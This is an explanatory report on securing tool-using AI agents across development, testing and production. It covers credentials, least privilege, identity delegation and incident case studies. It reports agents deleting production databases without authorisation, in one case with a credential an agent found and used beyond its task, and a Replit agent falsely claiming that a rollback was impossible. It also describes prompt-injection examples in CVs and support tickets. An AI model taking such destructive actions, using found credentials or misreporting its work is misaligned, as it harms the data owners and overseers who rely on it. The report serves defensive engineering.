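# Security of AI agents with tool access across development, testing and production environments

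## What are agents with tool access, and what separates development, testing and production?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions step by step and carries them out through tools, such as a database query, a command line, a cloud provider's control interface or a payment service. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. Engineers also call this software the harness. The request covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. For example, an agent with database access may change a company's order records by mistake, while a chatbot's wrong answer leaves them unchanged.

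Most organisations that build software keep separate copies of their systems, called environments. They develop in one, test in another and serve real users from a third, production. An agent usually runs in all three, and securing it means deciding what it may access in each and keeping those decisions consistent as new versions move towards production.

The example here is an invented online shop. Its support agent has three tools: one reads customers' tickets, one looks up orders, and one issues refunds of up to 50 dollars.

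### The agent loop

The model in an agent never runs anything itself. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes this arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies each tool and the required format of its inputs, the model replies with a structured request (a tool call), and other software runs the operation and returns the result. The programmer Simon Willison defines a tool as a function that the harness makes available to the model. The shop's agent might handle a ticket as follows.

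1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will read: the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the three tools, and a request to handle ticket 4127.
2. The model reads the context and returns a tool call to read ticket 4127.
3. The harness sends that request to the help-desk system together with a credential, a token which proves that the request comes from the shop's agent.
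4. The help desk returns the ticket, in which a customer complains of a broken mug. The harness adds this text to the context and queries the model again.
5. The model requests the order record, then a refund of 18 dollars, each by the same round trip. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary message with no tool call in it.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way. A single turn, from the user's request to the closing message, can include hundreds of tool calls (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Codex adds each result to the prompt for its next query, so something it read early can still affect what it does much later.

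The harness is the natural place for security checks, because ordinary code there can refuse or log a call before it runs. The harness can also hold the credential, because Anthropic's model receives only the description and result of a tool that runs on the customer's side, never its code. But not every tool call goes through the harness first. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and usually reports those calls to the customer's software only after they finish. In Codex, the sandbox (an isolated place to run code, with limited access to files and networks) covers only the built-in shell tool. According to Bolin, tools that a user connects from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A team therefore has to find out where the checks happen for each tool.

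### Why an agent differs from ordinary software

A conventional refund program might pay out whenever a customer reports damage to an item worth less than 50 dollars. A reviewer can read that program before it runs and list everything it could do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app's developer declares its permissions at installation, and an analyst can check the code against them. An agent has no fixed program to check, because in effect it writes a new one for each task.

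This makes it hard to decide permissions beforehand, because the right ones depend on what the user will ask for. In one of their examples, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write.

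An agent also does not reliably take the same actions when given the same input. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts, attributes this to randomness in the model, differences in context and changes in the surroundings. One successful test is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a fixed program. This variability also limits how well a model can serve as a guard. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time still leaves an attacker the 1% of cases in which it fails.

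The text an agent reads while it works can also change what it does, and often the user wants this. An agent asked to summarise one GitLab issue, for example, may find that it depends on another and summarise both. In prompt injection, someone exploits this flexibility by hiding instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. In the shop, a customer could end a complaint with a line addressed to "support staff" that orders refunds on five other purchases. That line would enter the agent's context at step 4, along with the report of the broken mug.

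Database engineers faced a similar problem years ago with SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form. They solved it with queries that keep commands and data separate, so the database never runs the data as commands. David C argues that the same kind of fix isn't possible for language models, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and does not distinguish internally between instructions and data. Filters and special training can make an attack less likely to succeed, but they may never rule it out, so the design has to limit what a successful attack can do.

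A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at the computer company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information. The code that wrote the output had been correct until someone gave the compiler this extra permission. After that, the compiler could act on the user's authority or its own, but had no way to indicate which it was using.

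The shop's agent is in the same position, since its authority to pay refunds comes from the shop while the text that prompts a refund comes from a customer. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason, and repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Taken literally, this rule would disable the refund tool as soon as the agent opened a ticket, and the agent's job is to read tickets from strangers. If the shop wants automatic refunds, it has to accept some risk and limit it.

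An agent can cause harm even when nobody attacks it. NIST's new risks of agents include the behaviour of models that nobody has tampered with, such as a model that meets the letter of its objective in a way its designers didn't want. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent told to maximise a server's uptime that turns off security updates because they cause restarts. Similarly, if the shop judged its agent by the number of satisfied customers, the agent might refund everybody.

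### Credentials, scope and blast radius

A credential is anything that proves an identity to a service, such as a token, a key or a certificate. Its confidential part is called the secret, and anyone who holds the secret can act under that identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal agents' secrets when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. The theft can be hard to notice because the attacker's actions appear in the logs under a trusted name.

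The scope of a credential is the set of operations and resources for which it is valid. It can be wider than what the tool using it allows. Suppose the code of the shop's refund tool rejects any amount above 50 dollars, but the payment key behind the tool is valid for refunds of any size. The limit still applies to a customer who manipulates the agent through a ticket, but a thief who copies the key can bypass it by issuing refunds without the tool.

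The usual remedy for excess scope is least privilege, which NIST's security glossary defines as restricting users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access necessary for their assigned tasks. By that standard, the order tool's credential should let it read orders but not change them, and the payment key in the example is too broad.

Blast radius is how much damage one action can do. For a single refund it is 50 dollars, but the loop can repeat, so an agent that makes 200 refund calls in one turn can give away 10,000 dollars without breaking the limit. Connections between systems widen the radius further. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent much like the shop's. An organisation adds a scheduling component from another company to the agent without reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker compromises the component, uses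 the agent to call account functions because permissions are checked only at start-up, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Better separation between the agents would have confined the damage to the first one.

### The three environments

In development, programmers change the agent's instructions, tools and harness, and failures are routine. In testing, a team runs a candidate version against known cases and decides whether to promote it to the next environment. Some organisations add a staging environment, where they test the version a final time in conditions close to those of production. The production environment serves real users and holds real data.

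Governments have long told their own agencies to keep development, testing and production environments separate. The security manual of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, recommends at least three environments, with a documented policy that strictly limits what passes between them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) require separation to make faulty or malicious content less likely to reach production, and allow changes to software only in development environments. The guidelines use "software developers" to mean both humans and AI, so an agent that writes code is subject to the same rules as a human developer.

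The international standard ISO/IEC 27002, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), gives more detailed reasons for separating the environments. Developers and testers with access to production can alter files by accident, run untested code or expose confidential data. Test results also mean little if the system being tested keeps changing. The standard therefore recommends that no single person be able to change both development and production without prior review. It also suggests labelling each environment on screen so that people don't forget which one they are in. In the US state of Georgia, the Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments* requires production passwords to differ from those used for development and testing. That rule is more pressing with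 agents, and several incidents in 2025 and 2026 began with an agent working outside production.

For the invented shop, the three environments look like this. The agent's instructions and the 50-dollar check are the same in all of them.

| | Development | Testing | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket tool | Reads a file of made-up tickets | Reads a test help desk, with some hostile tickets among the ordinary ones | Reads the live help desk |
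| Order tool | Queries a small practice database | Queries a separate test database | Queries the live order database |
| Refund tool | A stand-in that records the request and always reports success | The payment provider's test mode, where no money moves | The payment provider's live mode, where real money moves |
| Credentials | A password for the practice database | A test help-desk token, a test database password and a test payment key | A live help-desk token, a read-only database password and a live payment key |
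| Data | 20 made-up orders | 5,000 past orders with names, addresses and card details replaced | Every customer's tickets, orders and personal details |

Bureau of Indian Standards text allows organisations to deliberately blur the boundaries between development, testing and production, for example by releasing a new version to a small group of pilot users. If the shop tried a new agent on one ticket in a hundred, it would be testing in production with real refunds.

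### Alike enough to test, separate enough to contain mistakes

ISO/IEC 27002 also recommends that the test environment match production as closely as possible, so that tests are reliable and the new system does not introduce unnoticed weaknesses. This recommendation is in tension with the need to keep environments separate enough that a mistake in one cannot reach another, but both must be met.

The refund tool shows how the two aims conflict. In development it always reports success, whereas a live payment service sometimes pays the customer and then fails to confirm it. An agent that gets no confirmation might issue the refund again, and no test against the stand-in would reveal this. The provider's test mode is better than the stand-in if it can simulate the missing confirmation. The most realistic test would use the live payment key on real orders, but every wrong refund would cost real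 money.

A team can resolve part of the conflict by distinguishing how an environment behaves from what it can reach. The shop can give its test agent the same tools and limits as the live agent, and a payment key with the same kinds of permission, provided that the live payment service rejects that key. This setup needs upkeep because a running system's settings can change from the approved ones without authorization, which is called configuration drift.

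The Bureau of Indian Standards text says acceptance testing can need large volumes of data as close as possible to real data, but advises against copying sensitive information into a test environment without equivalent protection there. An organisation that does copy real records should authorise and log each copy, remove or mask the sensitive parts, and delete the copy straight after the test. Masking has a particular drawback for testing agents, because it can remove attacks hidden in the data. If an attacker has hidden an instruction in the address field of an order, replacing customers' addresses also deletes the instruction, so the test agent never encounters it.

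## How does an agent working on a test system come to damage a production one?

An agent working on a test system can damage production when something connects the two, such as a shared database, a credential that works in both, or a file that describes the wrong environment. Each led to a real deletion in 2025 or 2026, and none of these cases involved an attacker.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service on which people build and host apps by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app on it. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the agent still deleted the app's production database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The app was a demo, but heise online's *Artificial intelligence*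 notes that its data was real.

Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production, so any command the agent ran while developing the app also ran on live data. SaaStr admits that its team had not realised this. Lemkin's team imposed the freeze only through written instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and SaaStr found no way to enforce a freeze in Replit itself. When some of its database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands.

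The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack pointed to Replit's documentation, which already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr attributes the error to the agent's lack of access to that documentation. Lemkin recovered the data himself, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. The company began giving each app separate development and production databases. Developers now have to move database changes into production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit also now gives DATABASE_URL, the setting an app uses to find its database, a different value in each environment. In the agent's sessions, it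 points to the development database.

Separate databases would have saved Lemkin's records, because the same commands would have destroyed only development data. An enforced freeze would also have prevented this deletion, but the data would have been protected only until the freeze ended. Replit added a planning-only mode, in which the agent discusses changes without making them, though SaaStr doubts that this is equivalent to an enforced freeze. Correct information about the rollback would have spared Lemkin a fright, but it would not have prevented the deletion.

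### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but its agent still reached production and deleted data there. The company makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles, and runs it on Railway, a cloud hosting service. Its founder described the incident on X on 25 April 2026 and dated the deletion to the previous afternoon (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Some reports date it a day late, including Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

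The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, events went as follows.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which is the storage where a database keeps its files.
3. It looked for a credential that would let it do this, and found a Railway token in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
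4. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. The token was valid for every operation in the account.
5. The agent used the token to send one delete request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway carried out the request at once, without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume held the production database. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it.

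The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental offices to collect their cars, and the staff had no record of who they were.

Neither Crane nor Railway explains how the identifier of a production volume ended up in a staging task. The agent may have mistaken one volume for another, or the two environments may have shared something they should not have. Either way, assigning the agent to staging did not limit what its token could reach.

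### Where Crane and Railway differ

Railway published its own account four days after the deletion (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). It agrees with Crane's account on the sequence of events but differs on the token and the backups. Railway adds that an undo feature existed elsewhere in its product.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited and that each one gives complete control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway has four levels of access and PocketOS's token had the broadest. An account token reaches everything its owner can, a workspace token reaches one team's workspace, and a project token reaches a single environment within one project. The fourth level, OAuth, lets a user grant an outside application access to chosen resources. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make clear which level to pick.

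Crane created the token, so he probably chose its scope, perhaps without noticing that he had a choice. Railway's *Public API* describes a menu where a user gets an account token by selecting "No workspace", a label that doesn't suggest access to everything.

Railway's tokens can be limited by environment, despite what Crane says, but he is right that they cannot be limited by operation. That missing limit weakens Abdelwahab's claim that the right scope already existed. If Crane needed to manage the domains of his live service, the narrowest suitable token was a project token for production. A writer at The Daily WTF, a blog about software failures, went through the steps to create one and concluded that it could still delete production volumes. Limiting the token by environment would have protected PocketOS only if the domain work had been outside production.

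Customers had asked for narrower tokens before. In about 2024, a customer reported on Railway's forum that a project token did not work and was told to use an account token instead (pascal, in *API key with restricted scope?*). The customer later found that project tokens needed a differently named header in each request, which the documentation did not mention. By August 2026, Railway was advising users to choose the narrowest token that does the job. That month, a customer wanted a read-only token for an agent and learned that Railway had none (dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*).

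Both sides agree that the API offered no way to undo the deletion. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the website where they manage their services, had 48 hours to reverse it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the agent had called an old part of the API that lacked the delay. Railway closed this gap within about a week, and its *Changelog #0288* announced the same 48 hours for deletions through the API. The protection apparently does not cover wiping, which empties a volume without deleting it. A customer who accidentally replaced a database volume in May was warned of this (muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*).

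Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts of the backups can both be true. Crane complains that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. Abdelwahab answers that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable to the customer. PocketOS therefore lost every recent copy that it could see and restore by itself, while Railway still had one. A user called tlonny had already raised this risk in an earlier forum thread, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. tlonny often wiped test volumes and worried about wiping production by mistake and losing the backups too. In December 2026 Railway's *Backups* still listed this limitation, and Railway recommends exporting separate copies to protect against the deletion of a volume.

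Accounts of the final loss vary mainly because people wrote them at different times. On Saturday Crane had only a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab states that PocketOS has all of it back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident database, records "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery. Most likely, the incident caused one to two days of serious disruption and little or no permanent loss.

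Crane and Cooper both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. But Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether the data could be recovered. A usable copy existed the whole time, but he had no way to find that out.

### Would one change have prevented the loss?

At PocketOS, any one of several changes would have prevented the deletion or the lasting loss of data. The table lists the two separately because some measures help only with the lasting loss.

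| Link in the chain | Change to that link alone | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Credential mismatch in staging | Give the task a working credential | No deletion that day, but another error could have prompted a similar repair |
| Agent's choice to delete | Have the agent stop and ask | No deletion, if the model complies |
| Token in a readable file | Keep the token out of the agent's reach | No deletion, unless the agent finds another credential |
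| Token valid for the whole account | Limit it to staging | Production is safe |
| | Limit it to the production environment | The agent can still delete the volume |
| | Limit it to domain operations | Production is safe, but Railway offered no such token |
| No confirmation | Require the volume's name | Uncertain, because an agent can type a name |
| Immediate deletion | Extend the 48-hour undo to the API | An interruption, which PocketOS can end itself |
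| Backups tied to the volume | Keep a recent copy with another provider | An outage, but little lost data |

The most dependable changes work regardless of what the model does. A token that is invalid in production will always fail there, whereas an instruction to ask first works only when the model follows it. The mismatch is the least useful cause to fix, because test systems constantly produce errors and an agent's job is often to fix them.

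Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. The writer at The Daily WTF is sceptical, because most cloud providers' APIs require no confirmation. The providers assume that anyone with a valid credential intends the request. That assumption is reasonable for a script that an engineer wrote and reviewed, but much weaker for an agent that came across a token during its task. Still, confirmations would hold up the automatic scripts that many companies run through Railway's API until a person responded. Delaying deletion lets those scripts run and keeps the data recoverable, so it is the better choice here.

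A person's approval also depends on what that person understands. Two months before the PocketOS deletion, Alexey Grigorev watched an agent announce a destructive command and let it continue. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers data engineering courses, and described the accident under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. The deletion took place on 26 February 2026, and the story spread in March.

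Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to Amazon's cloud. The move used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a "state file". Claude Code advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month.

The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and copied over the old Terraform folder for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. It then proposed to remove the duplicates with Terraform's "destroy" command. This seemed logical to Grigorev because Terraform had created the duplicates.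 The command deleted the course platform's database and network, along with the backups he could see.

Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, but the decision to combine the two sites mattered at least as much. If the sites had been set up separately, cleaning up one would not have required the other's state file.

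Narrower credentials would have helped Grigorev less than they would have helped Crane, because Grigorev wanted the agent to delete resources in the account that held production. He needed to see exactly what the command would remove. He now reviews Terraform's list of planned changes himself and runs the commands by hand.

### What an agent's "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume's identifier, and had broken every principle it had been given. Crane presents this as the agent going on the record. Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, also calls the explanation revealing in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*.

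A model answers such a question as it answers any other, by generating a plausible continuation of its context, which contains the agent's rules, its tool calls and their results. The writer at The Daily WTF points out that the agent can list the rules it broke because they are in its context, and adds that with the right prompting it would also confess to something it did not do.

The reply can therefore be accurate about what the agent did, since the context holds a record of that. It is much weaker evidence of why the agent did it, because the model writes its explanation afterwards, and this need not match whatever produced the original choice. Crane did not publish any reasoning that the model wrote before sending the delete request, which would be better evidence, though still not proof.

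The wording of a question can also affect an agent's account of what it did. When Lemkin discovered the Replit deletion, he asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze. The question already contained the charge, and according to Tom's Hardware, the agent agreed and then listed its own offences. The agent sounded just as frank when it falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible.

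In the PocketOS confession, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the program that programmers use to track versions of their code, and admitted to violating it. But deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule as worded did not cover what the agent had done. The agent probably should have applied the rule's purpose to other destructive commands too. Still, it readily admitted to breaking a rule that does not quite apply, which looks more like a fitting answer to an accusation than a report of what happened inside the model.

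Investigators can use such a reply as a source of leads. For example, Railway could check the remark about shared identifiers against its records. The recorded request, the token's scope and the lack of a delay in the API explain how the data disappeared, without relying on anything the agent wrote about itself.

### Who was at fault?

Replit's chief executive accepted that the deletion should have been impossible. Grigorev, who was the customer in his case, called the accident "my fault". The parties in the PocketOS case disagreed about who was at fault.

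Cooper described the cause to Leib as a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. The model did make a bad choice, since nobody had requested a deletion and a careful engineer would have asked before removing a volume to fix a credential. Crane blames Cursor for this, because both its built-in instructions and PocketOS's own rules failed to stop the agent. But he also stresses that he was paying for the best model he could get, so a customer could hardly have avoided the error by choosing another. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it confused a production environment with a test one and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data (Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). These cases show that a better model is not enough protection on its own, but they cannot show whether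 such errors are becoming rarer, since nobody reports the tasks that go well.

The writer at The Daily WTF puts more of the blame on PocketOS, which left a powerful token in a plain file, did not find out what the token could do, and relied on one provider for both its data and its recent backups. Information Age reported that when critics on social media made a similar point about access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". This is a poor defence, because an agent with a command line can usually read any file that its user can read, including one that holds a token, whether or not anyone intended that.

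The same writer also suggests that PocketOS had turned off Cursor's approval prompts for outside tools. This fits the evidence less well, because the agent deleted the volume with an ordinary shell command and did not use the connector that Railway provides for agents. Crane does not mention whether Cursor could run shell commands without approval. If it could, PocketOS had removed a check that might have let a person review the command before it ran.

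Crane's case against Railway is stronger than his case against Cursor. Every Railway token that could manage domains could also delete data, and the company had left the undo out of its API. Railway's response supports much of this criticism. The company has added the delay to the API, now delays the deletion of backups too, and has promised to make the choice of token clearer. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's connector, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the customer choose which projects an agent can reach. This is sensible advice, but the connector would not have stopped an agent that found an account token on the same computer.

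Guccione calls the incident an access control failure. His company sells products for managing credentials, so he has an interest in that diagnosis, but the sequence of events supports it. The model made a bad choice while working in staging, and the token let the agent delete a production database. Crane could have prevented that by keeping the token off the machine where the agent worked. Railway could have made such deletions reversible for every customer with one change to its API, which it made only after the incident. Both are at fault, but Railway more so, because its customers could not add an undo themselves or limit a token to managing domains.

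## Whose identity should an agent act under, and what should it be permitted to do?

The token that the PocketOS agent found belonged to Crane's account, so the delete request reached Railway as if Crane had sent it. Many organisations set up their agents this way on purpose. They lend the agent a person's login, or let it share a service account, which is an account made for programs. It is safer, but takes more work, to give the agent its own identity and have a named person delegate limited authority to it.

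### Borrowed, shared or its own

A coding agent on a programmer's laptop often runs under the programmer's account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agent identity, warns that this lets the agent impersonate its user. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that a log may show that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee or an agent did it. An administrator who suspends the account to stop the agent also locks out the programmer. And a successful prompt injection lets the attacker do anything the user is permitted to do. If the shop's agent used the login of Ana, the head of support, a malicious ticket could make it refund 2,000 dollars or export the customer list, because Ana is allowed to do both.

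Using a shared service account avoids giving the agent a person's login but has much the same faults. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a hurried team that gives a purchasing agent an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that nobody had authority to place. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system has approved the changes automatically. No named person is responsible for the agent. If several programs share such an account, their actions can't be told apart in the log, and closing the account stops them all.

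The service account also makes a confused deputy likely, because its permissions don't depend on who is asking. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security updates and has permission to write to any file. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

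The agencies recommend that each agent be a distinct principal (an identity to which a system can grant permissions) with its own keys or certificates. They also want a register of approved agents, and services that refuse any agent not in it. The shop can then see in the log that the support agent issued a refund under Ana's authority, and can withdraw the agent's access without touching hers. According to NHIMG's summary of a draft scheme for agent identity, a delegation has to preserve who authorised it, what it allows and when it ends. If Ana leaves the shop, her delegation should end too, and the agent should stop until someone else takes responsibility for it.

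Giving an agent its own identity does not by itself prevent a confused deputy. The update agent could have deleted the logs even with the best certificate available. The service has to check the requester's authority as well as the agent's, and allow only actions that both are authorized to take. The operating system in Hardy's compiler example had no way to do this, but a delegated token can name both parties. The request to delete the logs would then fail because the person who made it had no right to delete them.

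The log also has to be stored where the agent can't alter it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of Mitiga recommends relying on the log of the system that receives the request and treating the agent's report as an unverified claim. Mitiga sells security services, but the advice is sound, as the false statement about Replit's rollback shows.

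### From a person's approval to a short-lived token

OAuth is a standard that lets people authorise a program to act for them without giving it their password. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) notes that OAuth is already the main way of authorising agents in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

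1. The shop registers the support agent with an authorisation server, which is the service that issues tokens.
2. The harness sends Ana to that server, where she signs in. The harness never receives her password.
3. The server shows her the access that the agent needs: reading tickets and orders, and issuing refunds. Ana approves it.
4. The server sends the harness a one-time code. The harness returns the code with proof of its own identity, and gets an access token in exchange.
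5. The harness attaches the token to its requests. Each receiving service checks who issued the token, when it expires, which service it is for and what it permits.
6. If Ana withdraws her approval, the server issues no more tokens. One that is already in use may keep working until it expires, which is a good reason to make it expire soon.

The approval can last longer than any one token, so the harness can get a new token at night without asking Ana again.

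Step 4 leaves open how the harness will prove that it is the shop's support agent. It could present a stored password, but then the shop would have one more long-lived secret to protect. NIST reports that organisations often leave agents' keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

With workload identity, the platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity, so the program needs no stored password. SPIFFE is a framework for workload identity, and SPIRE is software that implements it.

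1. An administrator records which programs should get which names. For example, a program that starts from the shop's approved support-agent package on the production servers gets the name "production/support-agent".
2. When the program starts, it asks a SPIRE process on the same machine for its identity.
3. That process doesn't take the program's word for anything. It asks the operating system, or the software that manages the servers, which package the program came from and which account it runs under.
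4. If the answers match the administrator's record, SPIRE issues a certificate with that name and a short lifetime. The certificate comes with a private key, which the program uses to prove that the certificate is its own.
5. SPIRE renews the certificate for as long as the program runs and the record stands.

The same package on the test servers would get the name "testing/support-agent". The platform sets this name based on where the program is running, so text in the model's context can't change it. But the certificate identifies the program, not the source of its instructions, so an agent following injected instructions still has a valid certificate. If the agent has a command line that runs alongside the harness, commands run there may also qualify for the certificate. A team should therefore run the agent's code separately from the harness.

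The shop can now combine the two methods. For each ticket, the harness presents its certificate to the authorisation server, which looks up Ana's approval and issues a token like this one.

| Part of the token | Value for the broken mug |
|---|---|
| Agent | production/support-agent |
| Acting for | Ana, head of support |
| Task | Ticket 4127 |
| Permission | Refund up to 50 dollars on the order attached to that ticket |
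| Valid at | The production refund service only |
| Expires | Five minutes after issue |
| Usable by | Whoever holds the agent's private key |

Ordinary OAuth tokens are less specific. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, and their scopes are often as coarse as "refunds". NIST's post names an extension for each problem. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession requires the sender to prove that it holds a matching private key, so a stolen token can't be used without that key. Rich Authorization Requests let a program specify details in its permission request, such as an amount or a particular order. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

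The receiving service has to support all this. If the shop's payment provider accepts only an ordinary key, the shop can put a small refund service in front of it. The agent sends its token to the refund service, which checks the token and uses the key to issue the refund.

A short token lifetime does more to stop an agent from using an old token it finds than to limit what it does with a valid one. A five-minute token would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, because the deletion took only seconds. But if Crane's old token had already expired, finding it would have done no harm.

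Delegation gets harder when one agent calls another. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires* describes a chain in which agent A calls agent B, which calls service C. The service often receives only B's credential, without the limits that the user set for A. If the shop's support agent asked a delivery agent to arrange a replacement mug, the delivery agent might use its own permission to send any product to any address. A proposed standard called Transaction Tokens would carry the original authority along the chain, so that each agent could pass on no more than it received. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that every such delegation have an expiry time and leave a record of who granted what to whom.

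### Why each call needs its own decision

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and the other cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published guidance that describes excess privilege as a central danger of agents. In one scenario, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

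They also warn about stale permission decisions. A system that checks an agent's rights only at start-up will keep allowing actions after the reasons for allowing them have gone. Ana might withdraw her approval, or a colleague might refund the mug by hand while the agent is still reading the ticket. A start-up check also can't consider the amount or the order number, because the model hasn't chosen them yet. The agencies therefore recommend a central decision point that approves or denies each action as it happens.

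Ordinary code, not the model, should decide whether to allow an action, because the model has just read whatever the attacker wrote. A false argument in a hostile ticket that leads the model to request a refund may also lead it to approve that request. Using a second model as judge helps somewhat, but an attacker can try to fool that one too. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it perhaps impossible to build provable defences when the "trusted computing base", the parts of a system on which its security depends, includes a language model. They recommend bringing in reliable information from outside it. For a refund, that information is in the order database and the help desk.

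Code that checks an agent's actions is also more useful where those actions are easy to recognise. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of browser agents, which act through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks is nearly useless, since the same click can "like" a post or delete an account. ceLLMate, a system for confining browser agents, instead checks the messages that the browser sends to websites, where the action is easier to recognise. Similarly, a check on the PocketOS agent's command-line tool would have had to work out from a line of text that the command would delete a volume, while Railway's API received an explicit request to delete it. If a service doesn't offer a suitable check, a team can put its own between the agent and the service, as the shop does with refunds.

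The Five Eyes agencies pair these checks with segmentation, which means dividing systems so that a break-in at one doesn't give access to another. They recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them, and separate domains for the riskiest. The shop could have one agent read tickets and another issue refunds. This would achieve little if the first agent could pass on free text, which might contain the hostile instruction, so it would be safer to limit that agent to passing on a ticket number and a reason from a fixed list.

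### A rule for the support agent

The shop's refund service could allow only refunds that meet all five conditions in the table below. The service looks up the facts itself. The link between ticket and order does not depend on the model, because the customer chooses the order on the help-desk form when opening the ticket.

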